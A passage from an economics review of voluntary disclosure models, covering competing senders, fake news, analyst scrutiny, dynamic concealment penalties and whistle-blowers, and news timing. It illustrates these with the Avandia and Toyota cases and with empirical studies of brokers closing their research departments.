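Kartik and colleagues conclude that some receivers would rather face one such sender than two. That can't happen when both firms are equally likely to be informed, because together they publish each value 80% of the time. But it can happen if the firm that wants a low price is informed only 20% of the time. The better-informed firm then withholds some middling values that it would publish if it were the only sender, so the public can learn them only from its poorly informed opponent. A receiver who cares most about those values would be better off without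 the opponent.

### When another source does harm

When senders have separate evidence, adding a sender always helps the receiver if disclosure is free or concealment is costly, because the receiver gets another message and the existing sender discloses at least as much as before. When disclosure is costly, the existing sender discloses less, and Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the receiver is worse off overall.

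In their example, the drug works with probability 0.5, and a sender is informed with probability 0.8. An informed sender has conclusive evidence 30% of the time. Otherwise it has weak evidence, which puts the probability that the drug works at either 0.3 or 0.7. Disclosure costs 0.36. The receiver wants an estimate as close as possible to the truth, which is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it fails.

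If the drug's maker is the only sender, it discloses both weak and conclusive good news. Silence lowers the receiver's estimate to 0.307, so disclosing weak good news, which yields 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, is slightly better than staying silent. The receiver's expected squared error is 0.1864.

If the maker faces an opponent who wants a low estimate and has the same cost of publishing, the maker no longer publishes weak good news, because it can expect an estimate of 0.464 by staying silent. The opponent withholds weak bad news for the same reason. Each side publishes only conclusive evidence, so the receiver hears from someone 24% of the time, down from 40% without the opponent. The expected squared error rises to 0.19.

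Raising the cost of disclosure can then help. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent gives up entirely and the maker again publishes all its good news, so the error returns to 0.1864. The receiver can also be worse off when one of several senders becomes more likely to be informed, although this would help the receiver if there were only one sender.

The harm in the example is about 2%, and it arises only when the disclosure cost exceeds a third of the gap between the worst and best possible prices and many senders have evidence just strong enough to publish. In the running example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, adding the 80% test reduces the expected squared error from 0.199 to 0.135, and the maker's reduced disclosure offsets less than 1% of the improvement.

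Even so, the example undermines the common argument for adversarial trials that two opposed parties will bring out the truth between them. Kartik and colleagues suggest that this argument is weakest where preparing evidence is expensive, as in litigation and arbitration. It is stronger where the law penalises concealment, as when prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. The same reasoning applies to information the receiver gathers itself, so a receiver that depends on a sender with a disclosure cost may do better by promising not to look elsewhere.

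### News that may be false

The discussion so far has assumed that investors know how reliable the outside source is. With anonymous reports and social media, they often have to judge its reliability too. Frenkel and colleagues cite a study of financial influencers on the platform StockTwits in which 28% gave advice that beat the market and 56% gave advice that did worse. The influencers whose advice did worse had more followers.

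In Frenkel and colleagues' 2024 model, the firm may disclose v at no cost before a news report appears. If the firm is informed, the report may be real and give v exactly, or fake and give a random number from the same distribution as v. If the firm is uninformed, the report is always fake, as it would be for a clinical trial whose results the firm does not yet have. Investors can take the firm's silence as a clue to whether a report is real, since a firm with good news would normally have published it.

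That clue makes an ordinary disclosure threshold impossible. Suppose that in the running example half the reports about informed firms are real, and investors expect a threshold of 0.35. A firm stays silent, and its reported value is 0.36. Investors conclude the report is fake, because an informed firm worth 0.36 would have disclosed. A fake report makes it more likely that the firm is uninformed, so they pay 0.366. If the reported value is 0.34, the report could be real, and investors pay only 0.352.

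The price of a silent firm therefore jumps when the report crosses the threshold. A firm worth slightly more than 0.35 expects a higher price from staying silent than one worth slightly less, because investors would think a real report about the first firm was fake. If the firm below the threshold is willing to stay silent, the one above it strictly prefers to, which contradicts the assumption that it discloses. Frenkel and colleagues prove that the same contradiction arises at every possible threshold.

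Instead, firms in a middle range disclose at random, with a probability that rises with v. As v rises through this range, investors gradually become less willing to believe a report about a silent firm, so the price does not jump. Solving the equations for the running example gives the following ranges. The last column shows the threshold when investors can recognise real reports, as in the earlier leak models.

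| Share of reports about informed firms that are real | Always silent below | Always disclose above | Threshold if investors recognise real reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 50% | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| 90% | 0.434 | 0.450 | 0.458 |

Frenkel and colleagues prove that the news crowds out disclosure for any distribution of v. In this example, it crowds out less than recognisable leaks would. Frenkel and colleagues also suggest that random disclosure may help explain why similar firms, or the same firm at different times, disclose so differently. The example gives little support for that idea, because disclosure is random for fewer than 2% of values in either case.

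If the firm sees the report before it decides, it does not need to randomise. When half the reports are real, a report of 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.218, because investors partly believe it and silence becomes less valuable. Higher reports raise the threshold, but only up to 0.366. If the firm stays silent after a report above 0.366, the report looks fake, so investors ignore its number.

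### When distrust of the news hurts the firm

The jump in price depends on fake news being a sign that the firm is uninformed. If reports are equally likely to be real whether or not the firm is informed, the jump goes the other way and a single threshold can exist. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman make this assumption in *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), where the firm can disclose before or after the news. Frenkel and colleagues describe that paper's equilibrium as an ordinary threshold, and show that the same assumption allows one in their own model.

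In the running example, suppose half of all reports are real in either case, and the threshold is 0.335. Investors then value a silent firm at about 0.327 if the report is just below 0.335, but at only 0.317 if it is just above, so slightly better news lowers the price. Investors become less willing to believe the report, and without it they would value a silent firm at 0.310, because a fake report no longer suggests that the firm is uninformed. In the clinical trial case, the corresponding estimate was 0.366, above the threshold, so distrust of the report helped the firm.

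The drop in price removes the temptation that ruled out a threshold before, since a firm just above the threshold now gains less from silence than one just below it. In this example, several thresholds between about 0.333 and 0.339 are possible, all above the threshold of 0.309 without news. This differs from the earlier result that a third party has no effect if it is equally likely to reveal v in either case, because a firm with bad news can now hope that a flattering fake report will raise its price. In the earlier case, investors knew that whatever the third party published was true.

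### Analysts who check what firms disclose

Analysts also spend much of their time interpreting what firms have already said. In Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts*, a firm can prove a fact, such as a gain in market share, but can't prove how much that fact will contribute to profits. The firm's value is the product of the two,

v = x·q,

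where x is the provable fact and q, between zero and one, is its quality. If the firm discloses x, an analyst investigates and may discover q. If the firm says nothing, the analyst has nothing to investigate.

Scrutiny therefore makes disclosure risky, whereas in the leak models the firm risked exposure by staying silent. A firm whose market share grew only because it cut its prices might prefer to say nothing rather than have an analyst explain the growth. For each x, the firm discloses only if q is high enough.

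A simplified version of their example shows the size of the effect. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let q be uniform on [0,1], and let the firm be informed half the time. If the analyst discovers q less than two thirds of the time, every informed firm with x = 1 discloses. If the analyst discovers q 80% of the time, such firms with the lowest 7% of qualities stay silent, and at 90%, those with the lowest 12% do.

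The better the news, the lower the quality required for a firm to disclose it. A firm with a very large gain in market share will announce it even if the quality is poor, while a firm with a small gain will announce it only if the quality is high. Good news is therefore less reliable on average, and Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan find that analysts examine it more closely. They cite evidence that managers forecast bad news less often than good news, but more accurately.

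Better mandatory accounts have a similar effect to better analysts, because they help analysts work out q. In the version with two values of x, more precise accounts lead to fewer but more reliable voluntary disclosures. Conservative accounts, which confirm high quality more readily than they expose low quality, lead to more disclosures, but of lower average quality. These results depend on analysts investigating silent firms less thoroughly than those that disclose, so that silence protects a firm with low q.

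### Investors with information of their own

Investors who trade on private information are another partial source, because their trades move the price towards v. Einhorn's *Competing Information Sources* (2018) combines such trading with voluntary disclosure. However, according to Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith's *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023), investors in Einhorn's model learn nothing from silence. Frenkel and colleagues add that the manager's strategic choice in that model concerns a noise term, not the firm's underlying value.

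In Banerjee and colleagues' model, many risk-averse investors each have a rough private estimate of v, while other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, so the price reveals only part of what investors know. A manager who stays silent with bad news can therefore expect a lower price than one who stays silent with better news.

How investors' private information affects disclosure depends on why firms stay silent. If disclosure is costly and investors know that the manager is informed, more precise private information reduces disclosure, at least when the cost is high. This is because, as in Kartik and colleagues' model, the firm at the threshold is worth more than investors infer from its silence, and it expects trading to correct part of the error. If disclosure is free but investors don't know whether the manager is informed, more private information increases disclosure once that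 information is precise enough, because investors can then better tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing.

The second result is consistent with the irrelevance result, which also assumes free disclosure, because the two models differ in how many states they allow. With only two states, a sender and investors who have the same average estimate agree about everything. When v can take many values and the manager knows it exactly, the manager and investors can have the same average estimate and still disagree about how far v might be from it.

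Suppose that in the running example, without private trading, a crude public report reveals whether v is above or below 0.5. Each half is then a smaller copy of the original problem, with a disclosure threshold of 0.155 in the lower half and 0.655 in the upper half. A firm worth 0.25, which used to stay silent, now discloses, and a firm worth 0.6, which used to disclose, now stays silent. The report changes which informed firms withhold, but they still withhold 31% of the time overall.

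### When public information crowds in disclosure

Banerjee and colleagues also ask what happens when public information, such as mandatory accounts, becomes more precise. Earlier models usually predicted less voluntary disclosure or no change. Less uncertain investors have less reason to fear the worst when a firm is silent, so silence becomes more attractive to the firm. Informed and risk-averse traders add two further effects.

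When investors have better public information, they rely less on their private estimates, so the price of a silent firm follows v less closely. This encourages disclosure when disclosure is costly and discourages it when investors are unsure whether the manager is informed. Private information has the opposite effects.

The other works through mispricing. If investors know that a silent manager is informed, they know the firm can't be worth much more than the threshold but could be worth far less. Buying the shares is then riskier than betting against them, so silent firms trade below their expected value. If the manager may know nothing, the firm could still turn out to be excellent, so betting against it is risky and its shares can trade above their expected value. Better public information reduces both kinds of mispricing, which makes silence more attractive to an undervalued firm and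 less attractive to an overvalued one.

| Why firms stay silent | Better public information increases disclosure when | It reduces disclosure when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is costly | The cost is high and investors' private information is precise | Firms disclose more than half the time, or private information is imprecise |
| The manager may be uninformed | Private information is not too precise, over some range of public precision | Private information is very precise |

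The case for crowding in is more fragile in the second row, because it relies on silent firms being overvalued. That requires investors to dislike the risk of large losses and the supply of shares to be small enough that the ordinary discount for risk does not outweigh the overvaluation. When firms stay silent because disclosure is costly, crowding in depends instead on trading by privately informed investors and disappears without them. Banerjee and colleagues cite evidence that informed trading fell after a US accounting rule required firms to report more about their business segments. This supports the idea that public information replaces private information, but not the further claim that this replacement leads to more voluntary disclosure.

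More precise public information can leave the market less informed overall. In Banerjee and colleagues' numerical examples, this happens when disclosure costs are low and the public information is still vague, because better public information discourages firms from publishing their own, much more accurate information. When firms can stay silent because they may know nothing, rather than because disclosure is costly, better public information leaves the market better informed in all the plotted cases.

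## When to disclose if news may break at any time

In the earlier models, senders decide once, or at most get a second chance after a leak. But a firm that knows its product is dangerous has to decide every day whether to keep quiet. Marinovic and Varas model this decision in continuous time.

In their model the firm's value, v, is either 1 or 0. It starts at 1, falls to 0 at rate λ0 and may recover at rate λ1, and only the manager sees these changes. Public news of the loss arrives at rate μ, but only while v is 0, so a report proves that v is 0. (In this section μ is a rate, not the prior mean.)

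The manager can disclose at any time. Disclosing good news costs c, while disclosing bad news is free. If a report reveals that the manager was hiding a loss, the manager pays a penalty that averages K. The manager's pay is proportional to the share price, so c and K are in years of pay at the top price of 1.

### Why the absence of news raises the price

Take permanent losses first (λ1 = 0), such as a regulator's ban on a drug. The no-disclosure price, P0, is then the probability that the firm is still healthy, and if no firm discloses, it changes at the rate

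μ·P0·(1 − P0) − λ0·P0.

The first term is the reassurance investors take from the absence of news, since a report would by now have exposed some of the firms with losses. The earlier example of the newspaper that prints only bad news worked the same way. The second term is the growing chance of a loss that nobody has reported.

The two terms cancel when P0 = 1 − λ0/μ, so the price of a silent firm can never fall below

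max(1 − λ0/μ, 0).

With λ0 = 0.1 and μ = 0.5 a year, the lower bound is 0.8. At that price, the possibility of a loss lowers the price by 0.08 a year, and the absence of news raises it by the same amount. If news arrives more slowly than losses occur, the bound is zero.

### Why firms pre-empt bad news only some of the time

A manager who hides a loss earns P0 a year and expects to pay μK a year in penalties. Once the loss is public, the price is zero, no matter who revealed it. Hiding the loss is therefore profitable as long as P0 is above μK. With K = 1.8, μK is 0.9, and the price takes about a year and a half to fall from 1 to 0.9.

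If every manager with a loss disclosed at that point, investors would take continued silence as proof that a firm is healthy and raise the price to 1. Managers with a loss would then gain again by staying silent, so none would disclose. But if none disclosed, the price would keep falling towards 0.8, where they would lose more by hiding the loss than they would gain.

The only stable outcome lies in between. Managers with losses disclose at random, at a rate that holds the price at exactly μK:

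h = λ0/(1 − μK) − μ.

In the example, h is 0.5 per year, so a manager with a loss has about a 4% chance of disclosing it in a given month. Firms reveal half of the hidden losses and outsiders reveal the rest. Once the price has reached 0.9, the average loss stays hidden for one year, compared with two years if firms never disclosed.

If the penalty grows with the length of the concealment, as damages tend to under US securities law, the randomness disappears and each manager discloses after a fixed delay. A silent firm may still be hiding a recent loss, so its silence does not prove that it is healthy. If K equals the number of years of concealment and the other numbers stay the same, the delay is about 1.8 years and the price of a silent firm settles at 0.89.

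### Why firms disclose less good news

Without a penalty, only healthy firms disclose. The price drifts down until a healthy firm finds it worth paying c to bring the price back to 1. Investors expect this, so the price of a firm that stays silent at that moment drops to zero. If c = 0.1 and the manager discounts future pay at 10% a year, healthy firms disclose whenever the price reaches about 0.91, roughly every 15 months. Other trigger prices are possible, but Marinovic and Varas select the equilibrium that is best for the manager, which here has the fewest costly disclosures.

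With K = 1.8, healthy firms stop disclosing. Investors know that firms with losses sometimes disclose them, so a silent firm keeps its price of 0.9. Disclosure would lift the price to 1, but the price would drift back within a year and a half. The temporary rise is worth about 0.06 to the manager, less than the disclosure cost, c = 0.1. If c were below 0.06, healthy firms would still disclose, and would do so before the price fell far enough for anyone to pre-empt bad news.

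Marinovic and Varas argue that a harsher legal environment can be a cheap way to get information to investors. In their model, a moderate penalty can also delay bad news. Without a penalty, a loss in this example stays hidden for about half a year on average, because firms with no good news are exposed each time others report theirs. With a penalty of K = 1.8, the average is just over a year. A penalty of 1.9 reduces it to about half a year, and a penalty of 2 ends concealment, because the expected penalty is then as large as the highest price.

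The penalty affects the manager in a similar way. Without it, the manager's expected spending on disclosure has a present value of 0.35. With K = 1.8, the manager spends nothing on disclosure but expects to pay 0.44 in penalties. Once K exceeds about 1.85, the manager is better off with the penalty than without it, and at K = 2 the manager pays neither disclosure costs nor penalties. Marinovic and Varas prove that a sufficiently high penalty always benefits the manager when losses are permanent. Their computations suggest that the same is true when losses are temporary but last long enough.

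### More scrutiny and heavier penalties

A heavier penalty always makes firms more likely to pre-empt bad news. In the example, h is zero at K = 1.6, 0.17 at 1.7, 0.5 at 1.8 and 1.5 at 1.9. The effect of more scrutiny is more complicated, because a higher μ raises both the expected penalty and the price of a silent firm. The table uses K = 1.8 and a c high enough to rule out good-news disclosure.

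| Rate of public news (μ) | Lower bound on the price | Expected penalty a year (μK) | Firms' own disclosure rate (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9.45 |

When μ is between about 0.13 and 0.42, firms never volunteer a loss. News arrives often enough to keep the price of silent firms high, but not often enough to make hiding a loss expensive. Marinovic and Varas describe the relation between μ and voluntary disclosure as U-shaped. Investors still learn of losses sooner as μ rises, because outside reports more than offset any drop in voluntary disclosure.

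If losses can be temporary, managers hide them longer, even after the price has fallen below μK. They do this at an expected cost to themselves, because the firm may recover before anyone finds out. Marinovic and Varas call this "gambling for resurrection", and cite a survey in which some finance chiefs said they delayed bad news in the hope of never having to release it. Firms also disclose good news again in this version, because once a loss has become public and the price is zero, a firm that recovers pays c to announce it.

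A fixed end date, such as the expiry of a drug's patent, also changes the timing of disclosure. The drug is worth less once the patent expires, so managers gain less from protecting its price as that date approaches. In a numerical example with a one-year patent, managers start disclosing bad news after 0.23 years and hide nothing after 0.45 years. With a three-year patent, they start after 1.29 years and hide nothing after 2.45 years. Longer patents may therefore delay news of side effects, but Marinovic and Varas said nobody had tested this prediction.

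### A whistle-blower who chooses whether to investigate

So far μ has been fixed, but outsiders look harder when they expect to find something. The US False Claims Act also gives them a financial incentive, because a whistle-blower can receive 15% to 25% of what the government recovers if the Justice Department joins the lawsuit. Marinovic and Varas therefore let a whistle-blower choose μ, at a running cost of k·μ, and receive a reward b for proving concealment.

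Investigation pays only if the chance that the firm is hiding a loss, 1 − P0, times the reward is at least k. The whistle-blower therefore waits until the price has fallen to 1 − k/b. From then on the manager must be indifferent between hiding and disclosing, which requires μK to equal that price, so

μ = (1 − k/b)/K.

Suppose K is again 1.8, the reward is a quarter of K, or 0.45, and k = 0.045. The whistle-blower starts investigating when the price reaches 0.9 and chooses μ = 0.5, and managers disclose losses at the same rate as before, 0.5 a year. The price reaches 0.9 sooner, after about one year, because no one is investigating until then and so the absence of news is not reassuring.

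The two cases differ when the penalty rises. With μ fixed at 0.5, any penalty K of 2 or more ends concealment. Here, doubling K to 3.6 also doubles the reward, so the whistle-blower starts looking earlier, at a price of 0.95. But firms now disclose more themselves, μ falls to 0.26, and 5% of silent firms still hide a loss. No penalty can reduce this share to zero, because a whistle-blower who expected to find nothing would stop looking, and firms could then hide losses safely.

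Investigation and voluntary disclosure of bad news both begin when the price has fallen far enough, so lawsuits and bad-news announcements can occur together even if neither causes the other. Marinovic and Varas offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that disclosing bad news provokes lawsuits.

Paying people to investigate can also waste money. Marinovic and Varas compare the cost of investigation with what firms would spend on announcing good news if there were no penalties. They leave out fines and rewards because these only transfer money. In their numerical examples, investigation costs more when k is high, though bad news reaches investors sooner.

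### Waiting for news that is due on a known date

Firms often know when outside news, such as an industry report or a competitor's results, will come. Acharya and colleagues study a firm that may hold information related to a public signal due on a known date. The firm can disclose before or after the signal, with no penalty for waiting. As in Dye's model, investors do not know whether the firm is informed.

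Disclosure is irreversible, so a firm that discloses early gives up the option to see the public signal first. If it waits and the signal is good, investors may value the firm at more than it is worth. If the signal is bad, the firm can still disclose what it knows.

In the running example, v is uniform on [0,1] and p = 0.8. Suppose a market report is due that will be good with probability v, so better firms are more likely to get a good one. The sender weights the prices before and after the report equally.

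| Stage | Informed firms disclose if v is above | Price of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| No report due | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Before the report | 0.367 | 0.312 |
| After a good report | No further disclosure | 0.519 |
| After a bad report | 0.193 | 0.193 |

A firm worth 0.35 stays silent before the report, even though the market values it at only 0.312. It waits because it has a 35% chance of a good report, which would raise its price to 0.519. If the report is bad, the firm discloses at once and its price becomes 0.35.

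A quarter of all informed firms disclose immediately after a bad report, and none do after a good one. Most of these announcements look like bad news. For example, disclosing raises the price of a firm worth 0.25 from 0.193 to 0.25, which is still below its price of 0.312 before the report. Acharya and colleagues use this result to explain why bad announcements, but not good ones, tend to cluster within an industry.

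Disclosures cluster after a bad report only if firms could have disclosed earlier, a condition the published abstract calls surprising. If informed firms in the example could disclose only after the report, 75% would do so after a good report and 65% after a bad one. When they can disclose earlier, the informed firms with the highest values do so before the report. A good report then raises the disclosure threshold above the value of every informed firm that is still silent, while a bad one lowers it enough that some of them disclose.

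Waiting becomes more attractive as the report date approaches, because the sender has to accept a low price for less time. If the price before the report gets only a tenth of the weight, the threshold for early disclosure rises to 0.467. In Acharya and colleagues' model, this can lead all firms to stay silent just before the news. The model also predicts that share returns will be skewed towards gains in quiet periods and towards losses when public news arrives.

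Concern for reputation, as well as waiting for public news, could cause such clusters. In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013) study managers who keep failing projects alive to protect their reputations. When a public shock forces even some good managers to abandon projects, others abandon theirs because they can blame the shock. The shock can therefore set off a cluster even if it reveals nothing about the other projects.

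### Before the news or after it

The two models predict different timing mainly because they differ in how they assume news affects a silent firm. In Marinovic and Varas's model, a report reveals v exactly and brings a penalty. Disclosure is therefore useful only before the report, and the firm cannot know when the report will come. In Acharya and colleagues' model, the news carries no penalty and leaves investors uncertain about v, so the firm loses little by waiting and can still correct investors if they become too pessimistic.

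Firms that disclose to pre-empt a report have the worst news and give up an inflated price to avoid the penalty, while firms that disclose in response to bad public news are worth more than investors now think. A study that counted both as "bad news disclosures" would mix opposite motives.

### Avandia and Toyota

Marinovic and Varas use Avandia and Toyota as examples of costly concealment. They trace GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion payment to the four employees' reports about Avandia, but according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the payment covered several drugs, and the four whistle-blower lawsuits concerned kickbacks and the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses. The company agreed to a fine of about $243 million for failing to report Avandia safety data and paid another $657 million over claims that it had promoted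 the drug misleadingly. Avandia's worldwide sales had been nearly $3.4 billion in 2006 alone, so the penalty for withholding data was small compared with the sales the company stood to lose.

GlaxoSmithKline had also disclosed some of the information. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) acknowledges that the company gave the missing data to the Food and Drug Administration in other forms, though not in the required annual reports. In 2005 the company told the agency that its own analysis suggested a 31% higher risk of certain heart problems, and it posted the finding on its website, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the critical 2007 study, recalls in *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology* that he found the trial data online. The company had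 posted the data under a settlement with New York's attorney general over its earlier concealment of antidepressant trials, and this made it easier for outsiders to discover what it had withheld about the heart risk.

The company also knew that the study was coming. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), a reviewer faxed the company the confidential manuscript on 3 May 2007, and the journal published the study on 21 May. The company's statistician found no statistical reason to disregard the results. A firm that wanted to avoid a concealment penalty could have used those weeks to disclose first. Instead, executives prepared a defence, and the company released interim results from its own trial after the study was published.

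That response looks more like Acharya and colleagues' model, in which a firm publishes favourable information after bad public news. The match is imperfect because the Senate staff found that the company had known since at least 2004 that the trial was too small to answer questions about heart safety. GlaxoSmithKline rejected the allegation that it had concealed safety information. The outside news was also less conclusive than a report in Marinovic and Varas's model. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* notes that the full trial results, which appeared in 2009, showed no increased risk of heart attack compared with standard drugs.

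Toyota's concealment was more active. After a fatal crash in August 2009, the company recalled eight models whose floor mats could trap the accelerator, and told the public that it had dealt with the root cause. According to the Justice Department, Toyota already knew of a second defect, which made pedals stick. In October it cancelled a planned redesign of the pedals and told staff to put nothing about the cancellation in writing, so that the safety regulator would not find out. In November it told the regulator about some of the complaints but withheld what it knew about their cause. It recalled the affected cars in early 2010 and later paid a $1.2 billion penalty.

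Managers in the model can only speak or stay silent, but Toyota also worked to reduce μ, the chance of discovery, while public attention was raising it. Disclosing bad news was also costly for Toyota. Its employees had celebrated a limited recall of floor mats in 2007 because a recall of the pedals could have cost more than $100 million. Marinovic and Varas note that their results hold when disclosing bad news is costly, if it costs less than disclosing good news. For a carmaker facing a recall, disclosing bad news probably costs more, which makes pre-emption less likely than the model suggests.

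## What firms did when outside scrutiny changed

Avandia and Toyota are single cases, so they don't show how firms usually respond when outsiders start or stop watching them. Comparing firms with many analysts to firms with few doesn't show this either, because analysts choose which firms to follow. An analyst may drop a company because its prospects are getting worse, and worse prospects also change what its managers want to publish. Researchers have therefore looked for analysts who left for reasons unrelated to the companies they covered.

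The analysts in these studies work for brokers, who pass the analysts' forecasts and recommendations on to clients. An analyst's report can reveal what a manager already knows. But a manager who says nothing about next quarter's earnings usually breaks no rule, and so faces little or no penalty if an analyst reveals the information first. Journalists and whistle-blowers who expose wrongdoing threaten managers with much larger penalties, and firms may respond to them differently.

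### Brokers that closed their research departments

Between 2000 and early 2008, 43 US brokers shut their research departments. Clients rarely paid for research directly, so brokers funded it from trading commissions, market-making and investment banking. Income from all three fell in the early 2000s, and a 2003 settlement with regulators made it harder to use investment banking revenue for research. When the Dutch bank ABN Amro closed its loss-making American share business in 2002, nearly 500 companies lost an analyst.

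*Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2009) used these closures to measure what happens when coverage falls. The closures ended coverage in 4,429 cases at 2,181 companies. For each case, Kelly and Ljungqvist compared the change at the affected company with the change at five companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio (accounting value relative to market value) that had not lost an analyst. This removes the effect of anything that happened to all such companies at the same time.

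Over the next three months, bid-ask spreads widened by 1.8% relative to the comparison companies, so a spread of 1% of the share price would have become about 1.018%. Prices also moved 1.4% more for each dollar traded, which is Yakov Amihud's measure of illiquidity. The average surprise to investors from earnings announcements grew by 13.8%. These estimates include the effect of anything the companies published to make up for the lost research, because Kelly and Ljungqvist did not separate it out.

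The effects on trading were small partly because the average company had 10.6 analysts before it lost one. Only seven companies lost all their coverage. Share prices reacted more visibly, falling 0.45% to 1.12% on the day of the announcement, depending on the benchmark. Kelly and Ljungqvist's 2012 article draws on three natural experiments. One of those in the draft was the loss of coverage caused by the 11 September 2001 attacks, which had the same effects as the closures.

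The design works only if the closures were unrelated to the affected companies' prospects. Kelly and Ljungqvist tested this by checking whether companies later reported lower earnings than analysts had forecast before the coverage ended. They did after ordinary departures, where the coefficient was −0.267, meaning the average surprise was 16.5% more negative than usual. After closures the coefficient was 0.008, practically zero.

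That test is weaker than it looks. The standard error for closures was 0.172, so the 95% confidence interval, about −0.33 to 0.35, includes the shortfall found after ordinary departures. The better argument is that a broker that closes its whole research department drops promising and struggling companies alike. Kelly and Ljungqvist left out brokers that only cut staff because those brokers could choose which analysts to let go.

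### How managers changed their forecasts

In *Shaping Liquidity* (2013), Balakrishnan, Billings, Kelly and Ljungqvist used the same closures to study how managers responded. They measured disclosure by earnings guidance, a manager's public forecast of quarterly earnings per share. They found 2,095 cases in which a company with a history of guidance lost an analyst, and matched each to a company that had not lost one but had similar size, analyst coverage, volatility and liquidity.

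Before losing an analyst, 27.5% of the affected companies issued a forecast in a given quarter. In the quarter of the loss, the share rose by 4.9 percentage points, or 17.8%, relative to the matched companies. The increase stayed between 3.3 and 4.2 points for the next three quarters. Companies did not start issuing more forecasts before the loss, which supports the claim that the closures caused the change.

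The additional forecasts were mostly bad news. The share of companies issuing a forecast below analysts' expectations rose by 2.9 percentage points from 18.3%, while good-news forecasts did not increase. Frenkel and colleagues' model predicts this if losing an analyst lowers the silence ratio, because the managers who then start to disclose have moderately bad news.

But Balakrishnan and colleagues counted a forecast as bad news if it was below the previous day's median analyst forecast, which can move when an analyst leaves. They also found that the remaining analysts' forecasts became more biased after a closure. If those analysts became more optimistic, the same manager forecasts would have fallen below the median more often. Some of the increase in bad news may therefore reflect a change in analysts' behaviour.

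The response depended heavily on which analyst had left. The table shows the rise in the probability of a forecast, in percentage points.

| Analyst lost | Rise | Compared with | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served retail investors | 6.1 | Served only institutions | 1.2 |
| Worked within 50 miles of the company's headquarters | 9.0 | Worked further away | 3.1 |
| Had a top ranking from *Institutional Investor* or the *Wall Street Journal* | 13.3 | Had no such ranking | 3.1 |
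| Added mainly information about the company itself | 5.6 | Added mainly information about its industry | 2.5 |

The figure of 1.2 is not statistically different from zero. Large investors can usually get similar research from another broker or do their own, so managers had little reason to replace an analyst who served only those investors. The last row also fits a model in which analysts and managers publish the same information, because managers did more to replace research about their own company than research about the industry. However, their response did not depend on whether the lost analyst had been more accurate than others, which is harder to explain if managers were replacing useful information.

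Managers did not respond to every loss of liquidity. Some brokers stopped making markets in a company's shares, meaning they no longer stood ready to buy and sell them. The shares became harder to trade, but the company issued no more forecasts than before. Managers seem to have understood that a forecast can replace an analyst's report but not a dealer's willingness to trade.

### How much liquidity the forecasts restored

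Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the companies' illiquidity rose by 0.010 relative to the matched companies, from an average of 0.049. Part of this increase disappeared in the next quarter. Frenkel and colleagues cite the result as support for both of their predictions, since companies disclosed more when analysts left but the market was still worse off overall. The claim that the market was worse off is less certain, because Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the recovery as partial in some places but elsewhere say that liquidity returned to near its earlier level.

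Companies with no history of guidance offer a test of whether the forecasts caused the recovery. They lost more liquidity at first, with illiquidity rising by 0.021, and did not significantly recover. Only 27 of the 769 began to issue forecasts in the following quarter. One reason may be that guidance is hard to stop, because investors treat stopping as a bad sign.

However, the companies without guidance were also smaller, worth about $4 billion on average compared with $7.9 billion for those with it, and had fewer analysts (4.8 compared with 6.9). Large companies may recover faster regardless of what their managers publish, for example because other investors are quicker to research them.

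Balakrishnan and colleagues also estimated the effect of guidance on liquidity directly. A simple regression suggests that a forecast lowers illiquidity in the next quarter by 0.010. When they used only the changes in guidance that followed the closures, the estimate was 0.075. Multiplied by the 4.9-point rise in forecasts, the larger estimate implies that the additional forecasts offset between a third and a half of the initial loss of liquidity, compared with less than a tenth under the simple estimate.

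The larger figure is based on the assumption that a past closure affects current liquidity only through the company's forecasts. If investors also adjust to the loss of an analyst in other ways, those adjustments produce some of the recovery that Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to managers.

The 4.9-point rise also overstates the average company's response, because the main sample leaves out companies with no history of guidance. These companies accounted for more than a quarter of the affected company-quarters, and few of them changed their behaviour.

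### Replacing analysts or winning them back

*Cover Me* (Anantharaman and Zhang, 2008) reached a similar result with a broader but less clean design. They studied 9,307 company-years between 1997 and 2006 and compared the change in the number of analysts in one year with the change in guidance over the following twelve months. They counted every piece of guidance separately, including forecasts of cash flow as well as earnings, so their measure would rise if a company forecast more things, even if it didn't forecast more often.

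Companies issued more guidance after losing analysts. The coefficient on the size of the loss was 0.080, with a p-value of 0.02. This draft relies on the order of events and on controls for growth, profitability and other factors that affect both coverage and guidance, but it doesn't isolate losses with an outside cause. Without the controls, changes in coverage had no significant correlation with changes in guidance. The version published in 2011 also reported a particularly strong response to losses that came from brokers shrinking. Some of these may be the staff cuts that Kelly and Ljungqvist thought too selective to use.

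The response appeared only after Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect in October 2000. The coefficient was 0.127 after the rule and not significant before it. Anantharaman and Zhang infer that managers were trying to win analysts back, which they could have done in private conversations before the rule. Reaching investors directly would have required public forecasts in both periods.

Balakrishnan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that managers were replacing the lost research for retail investors. The closures they study begin in 2000, so they can't compare behaviour before and after the rule in the same way. But they find no significant increase in the number of analysts in the quarter after a closure, so if managers were trying to attract new coverage, they did not succeed quickly. Neither study measures what managers intended, and a public forecast reaches both analysts and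 investors.

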